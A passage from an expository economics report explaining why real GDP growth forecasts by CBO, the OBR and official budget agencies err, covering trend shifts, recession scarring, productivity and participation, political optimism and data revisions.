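Forecasts of real growth miss for several reasons, some of which matter more or are easier to avoid than others. CBO attributes its largest errors mainly to changes in productivity growth and turning points in the business cycle. Political optimism and data revisions also contribute to forecast errors.

### Changes in trend growth are hard to detect

Suppose annual growth varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and each year is independent. The average of ten years of data then has a standard error of 2 / √10, or about 0.6 points. If growth averages 2 percent over a decade, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 percent.

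A forecaster does not have to wait until a change in the trend is statistically significant, and can give the new data some weight straight away. The best weight depends on how much trend growth usually changes. If changes in the trend have a standard deviation of τ, annual growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, and n years have passed since the change, the weight on average growth in those years should be

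τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, estimate that the trend in quarterly American GDP growth has had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points since 1981, compared with 1.9 points for the business cycle and 1.8 for other short-lived movements, all at annual rates. With a τ of 0.6 and a σ of 2, the weight on the new data is 31 percent after five years, 47 percent after ten and 64 percent after 20, and the rest goes to the old rate.

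If trend growth falls by one percentage point, the best possible forecast will on average still be 0.7 points too high after five years, 0.5 after ten and 0.4 after 20. This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows when the change happened, which real forecasters do not. Careful forecasters can therefore produce a run of overestimates like the OBR's after 2008, although the OBR adjusted more slowly than its own data justified.

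Economists have often treated such runs of errors as evidence that forecasters ignore information. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, object that the usual tests assume forecasters know the true model of the economy. They simulate rational forecasters who lack that knowledge, using a model in which some shocks change GDP permanently and others fade. The forecasters start in 1959 with a wide range of beliefs about the growth trend, the share of shocks that are permanent and how quickly the others fade. Each year they revise these beliefs using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities as evidence arrives, and they see only the GDP figures available at the time.

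The table compares their forecasts with CBO's from 1976 to 2019. The slope comes from the same kind of test that Hellwig applied to the IMF's forecasts. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means the forecast does not help predict which years will have fast growth.

| Years ahead | CBO: average error (points) | CBO: slope | Simulated: average error (points) | Simulated: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
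| 1 | −0.3 | 0.94 | +0.7 | 0.84 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.60 | +1.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.03 | +1.4 | 0.34 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −0.42 | +0.9 | −0.38 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.43 | +0.7 | −0.98 |

CBO's growth forecasts for three or more years ahead did not help to distinguish years of fast growth from years of slow growth. When its forecast for four years ahead was one point higher than usual, growth was on average 0.4 points lower than usual. One likely reason is that CBO forecast fast growth after the 2008 recession, but the economy grew slowly.

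CBO's growth forecasts show no statistically significant bias, and their successive errors are only weakly correlated. The evidence of bias and correlated errors is much stronger for interest rate forecasts. From 1981 to 2019, professional forecasters overestimated the three-month Treasury bill rate a year ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

Farmer and colleagues show that rational learning could have produced CBO's errors, but they do not show that it did. They chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced the patterns in CBO's record, but their simulated forecasters are still more optimistic than CBO at every horizon. Those forecasters start with beliefs about long-run growth centred on 4 percent a year, which was too high.

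Their simulations of interest rates are more informative about the speed of learning because the researchers set the true values themselves. In them, forecasters who initially underestimated how long changes in interest rates last still did so after almost 70 years of data. One reason is that a slowly fading shock and a permanent one fit the same short-run movements. Starting with much vaguer beliefs did not make the forecasts noticeably more accurate.

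### Output lost in a recession may not return

A recession is obvious within a year or so, but forecasters still have to judge how much of the lost output will come back. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found no significant rebound after financial crises in a large set of rich and poor countries. They also found that people had been too optimistic about growth before those crises.

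In a sample of 190 countries, the lasting loss of output averaged 5 percent after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10 percent after a banking crisis, and 15 percent when a country had both. A forecaster who expects output to recover fully within ten years would overestimate growth by about 0.5, 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points a year respectively.

These losses also affect forecasts made before a crisis. Suppose a country has a banking crisis in one decade out of five and permanently loses 10 percent of output each time. Forecasts that assume a normal decade will then be too high by about 0.2 points a year on average, and by more than one point a year in the decade of the crisis.

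Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, extended the finding to all kinds of recession, using data for 1974 to 2012. After a recession, growth typically returned to its old rate without first speeding up to recover the lost output. They advise forecasters to be more conservative about growth after recessions. They also distrust estimates of the output gap, which change whenever forecasters revise potential output.

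Critics have questioned the methods more than the size of the losses. In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov showed that the usual way of estimating how long a loss lasts is very sensitive to errors in the statistical model. Their own method, designed to be less sensitive, still gave a loss of about 10 percent after an average banking crisis, with little sign of recovery. Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, found that Cerra and Saxena had coded civil wars incorrectly. Cerra and Saxena had reported a partial rebound after civil wars, but with the correct coding the average war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other crisis they studied.

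The average loss is a poor guide to any one country. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their old growth rates but did not recover the lost output. Turkey's output eventually returned to its earlier trend after the country's 2000 crisis, and Mexico's rose above its earlier trend after 1994.

Milton Friedman's "plucking" model implies that growth should be unusually fast after a slump. In the model, output has a ceiling, and a recession pulls it down like a plucked string, after which it springs back. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena of research on lasting damage from recessions, describes evidence for the model. Deep recessions tend to have strong recoveries, while the length of an expansion does not predict the recession that follows. American recoveries fitted this pattern better before the 1990s than they have since.

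It is also unclear whether recessions cause the lasting losses. A recession could plausibly do permanent damage, because firms invest less and do less research in a slump, and people who are out of work for years lose skills. But a recession can also coincide with a slowdown that would have happened anyway. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found that output losses persisted whether or not a country had a banking crisis in 2007–08. Lasting damage from any deep recession could explain this, but so could a slowdown in trend growth in many countries at once.

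### Productivity and the labour force go wrong separately

Fernald and colleagues tried to separate the recession from the slowdown in the United States by comparing the recovery from mid-2009 to mid-2016 with the three before it. Output normally grows faster while unemployment is falling, so they estimated this effect from past data and removed it. After this adjustment, business output per person aged 16 and over grew 2.1 percent a year in the earlier recoveries and 0.3 percent a year after 2009. The shortfall of 1.8 percentage points a year added up to 13.5 percent of output over seven years.

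They also forecast the recovery statistically, using 123 economic series up to mid-2009. The table shows where the shortfall came from and the forecast error for each part. Figures are in percentage points a year, and a positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Part of business output per person | Shortfall from earlier recoveries | Error of the 2009 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.8 | +0.3 |
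| Output per hour | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| – of which total factor productivity | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Hours worked per person | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| – of which labour force participation | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| – of which other changes in hours | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Slow productivity growth accounts for just over half of the shortfall, and the falling share of people working or looking for work accounts for most of the rest. Investment matters little as a separate cause, because by 2016 the ratio of capital to output was close to its earlier trend.

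The statistical forecast's total error was small only because two large errors nearly cancelled. Output per hour grew one percentage point more slowly than forecast, while hours per person grew 0.7 points faster because unemployment fell more quickly than usual. The forecast for total GDP growth was 0.6 points too high, and weak government spending accounts for about half of that error.

Much of the fall in labor force participation was predictable. The baby-boom generation was about to retire, and in 2006 both CBO and economists at the Federal Reserve forecast a decline. Changes in the population's age, education, sex and marital status explain 1.2 percentage points of the 1.8-point fall between 2010 and 2016. The slowdown in productivity was much harder to foresee. Statistical tests date it to early 2006 or before, so the recession cannot have caused it, but the data available then showed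 it much less clearly than later figures do.

Other economists think the recession did more of the damage. A discussant of the paper argued that unemployment fell unusually fast after 2009, so using it to measure the recovery may exaggerate how much of the weakness was permanent. Using their own method, the discussant linked part of the weakness in productivity to low investment, but also found that the trend slowed before the crisis. Greg Mankiw suggested that people in their fifties and sixties who lost jobs in the recession may have retired for good, whereas the younger workers who lost jobs in 1982 had waited for new ones. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* supports that idea, finding that some American recessions permanently reduce employment and investment, partly by lowering participation, but leave output per worker largely unchanged.

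A forecaster in 2006 could have allowed for the fall in participation if ageing caused most of it, but would have had to predict the recession if that was the cause.

Errors in population forecasts are usually smaller than errors in productivity forecasts. CBO, for example, recently cut its forecast of population growth by 0.3 percentage points. If labour force growth falls by the same amount, and labour has a weight of two-thirds, GDP growth will be about 0.2 points a year lower. The true effect is probably smaller, because the expected loss of working-age people by 2035 is only about 1 percent of the working-age population, which would lower GDP growth by less than 0.1 points a year. These figures reflect a revision to a forecast, and the eventual forecast error could be larger if immigration policy changes again.

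### Governments have reasons to be optimistic

A high growth forecast makes future tax revenue look larger, so a government can put off spending cuts or tax rises. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, examined official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European. The forecasts overestimated growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 two years ahead and 1.8 three years ahead.

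The bias was worse in booms, when governments tended to assume that fast growth would continue. It was also worse in countries subject to the euro area's budget rules, which limit deficits to 3 percent of GDP. Every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with larger deficits forecast that their deficits would soon fall below the limit, according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*. Optimistic forecasts let them appear to comply without changing their policies. Chile, by contrast, underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.8 percentage points on average. It had reformed its budget process in 2000 to protect official forecasts from political pressure.

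Much of the 1.8-point average error three years ahead comes from the financial crisis. Frankel had about six such forecasts per country, mostly for years since 1999. The European Union's GDP fell by a little over 4 percent in 2009, so a government that had forecast growth of 2.5 percent for that year was almost 7 points too high. That miss alone adds more than one point to the average of six forecasts. Incentives alone cannot explain it, since hardly anybody predicted the crash.

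Errors at one to three years are also a poor guide to errors at ten. Frankel's average errors add up to a GDP forecast about 3.3 percent too high after three years. If the forecasts for the next seven years were right on average, the ten-year growth forecast would be only 0.3 points a year too high. If the third-year bias of 1.8 points continued through year ten, the forecast would be 1.6 points a year too high.

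Private forecasters have no budget to defend, yet they have made many of the same mistakes. Fernald and colleagues show that the Survey of Professional Forecasters regularly overestimated American output growth between 2010 and 2015. Forecasts by CBO, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and the President's economic advisers were similar. The long-range consensus forecasts that Kose and colleagues studied were also too high for most years after 2007.

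Incentives better explain the gap between official and private forecasts. Frankel cites research showing that Japanese official forecasts 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high on average and significantly less accurate than private ones. In the United States, the Administration's five-year forecasts exceeded the Blue Chip consensus by an average of 0.4 points a year. Political optimism probably accounts for no more than that, because the Administration's assumptions about its budget explain part of the gap.

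### The outcome itself changes

A forecaster can also miss because statisticians later revise their estimates of growth. For each year from 1992 to 2001, the Bureau of Economic Analysis published a first estimate of GDP growth early in the following year. These first estimates average 3.1 percent, but the current figure for the decade is 3.5 percent. For 2001 to 2010, the average was revised down from 2.2 to 1.8 percent. Much of that revision came from the financial crisis. The first estimate of growth in 2008 was 1.3 percent, and the current one is close to zero.

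The table shows how this affects the errors in CBO's view of trend growth, using the same forecasts as before. Growth is in percent a year and errors are in percentage points.

| Decade | CBO | First estimates | Current estimate | Error on first estimates | Error on current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 2.08 | 3.1 | 3.5 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 2001–2010 | 3.15 | 2.2 | 1.8 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

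Data revisions account for a little under a third of CBO's error in each decade. They made its forecasts look worse both times because the first estimates understated how much growth had changed. Revisions can also make forecasts look better, as Britain's 2026 revision did for the OBR's productivity forecasts.

Forecasters take even longer to recognise a slowdown if first estimates of growth understate it. A revision of 0.4 points a year is two-thirds of the 0.6-point standard error of a ten-year average, and waiting for more years of data does not correct the error in the early figures unless statisticians also revise them.

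### Which errors a better method could remove

Political optimism is the easiest source of error to remove, because a government can hand its forecasts to an independent body or compare them with private ones. Forecasters can also stop treating growth in a year without a recession as average growth. After a slump, they can assume that only part of the lost output will return, which would have reduced many of the errors made after 2009. Ageing is mostly predictable ten years ahead, although its effect on labour force participation is less certain.

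Correcting a known bias may improve accuracy only slightly. For US growth from 1992 onwards, removing all of the 10-year average's upward bias would lower its RMSE only from 1.0 to about 0.9 points. The 30-year average was more biased, and the same correction would lower its RMSE from 0.9 to about 0.6. Forecasters could have achieved part of that gain at the time, because the labour force slowdown that the 30-year average ignored was predictable. The rest depended on productivity growth, which a forecaster in 2000 could not have reliably predicted.

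The remaining 0.6 points is about what chance alone would produce if annual growth varies by 2 points. Even with better methods, forecasters cannot predict when the next recession will start, whether trend productivity growth is about to change or how statisticians will revise the figures. They can allow for the resulting errors by giving a range instead of a single number. In Lunsford and West's backtest, several simple models gave 68 percent ranges for GDP growth ten years ahead that contained close to 68 percent of outcomes.
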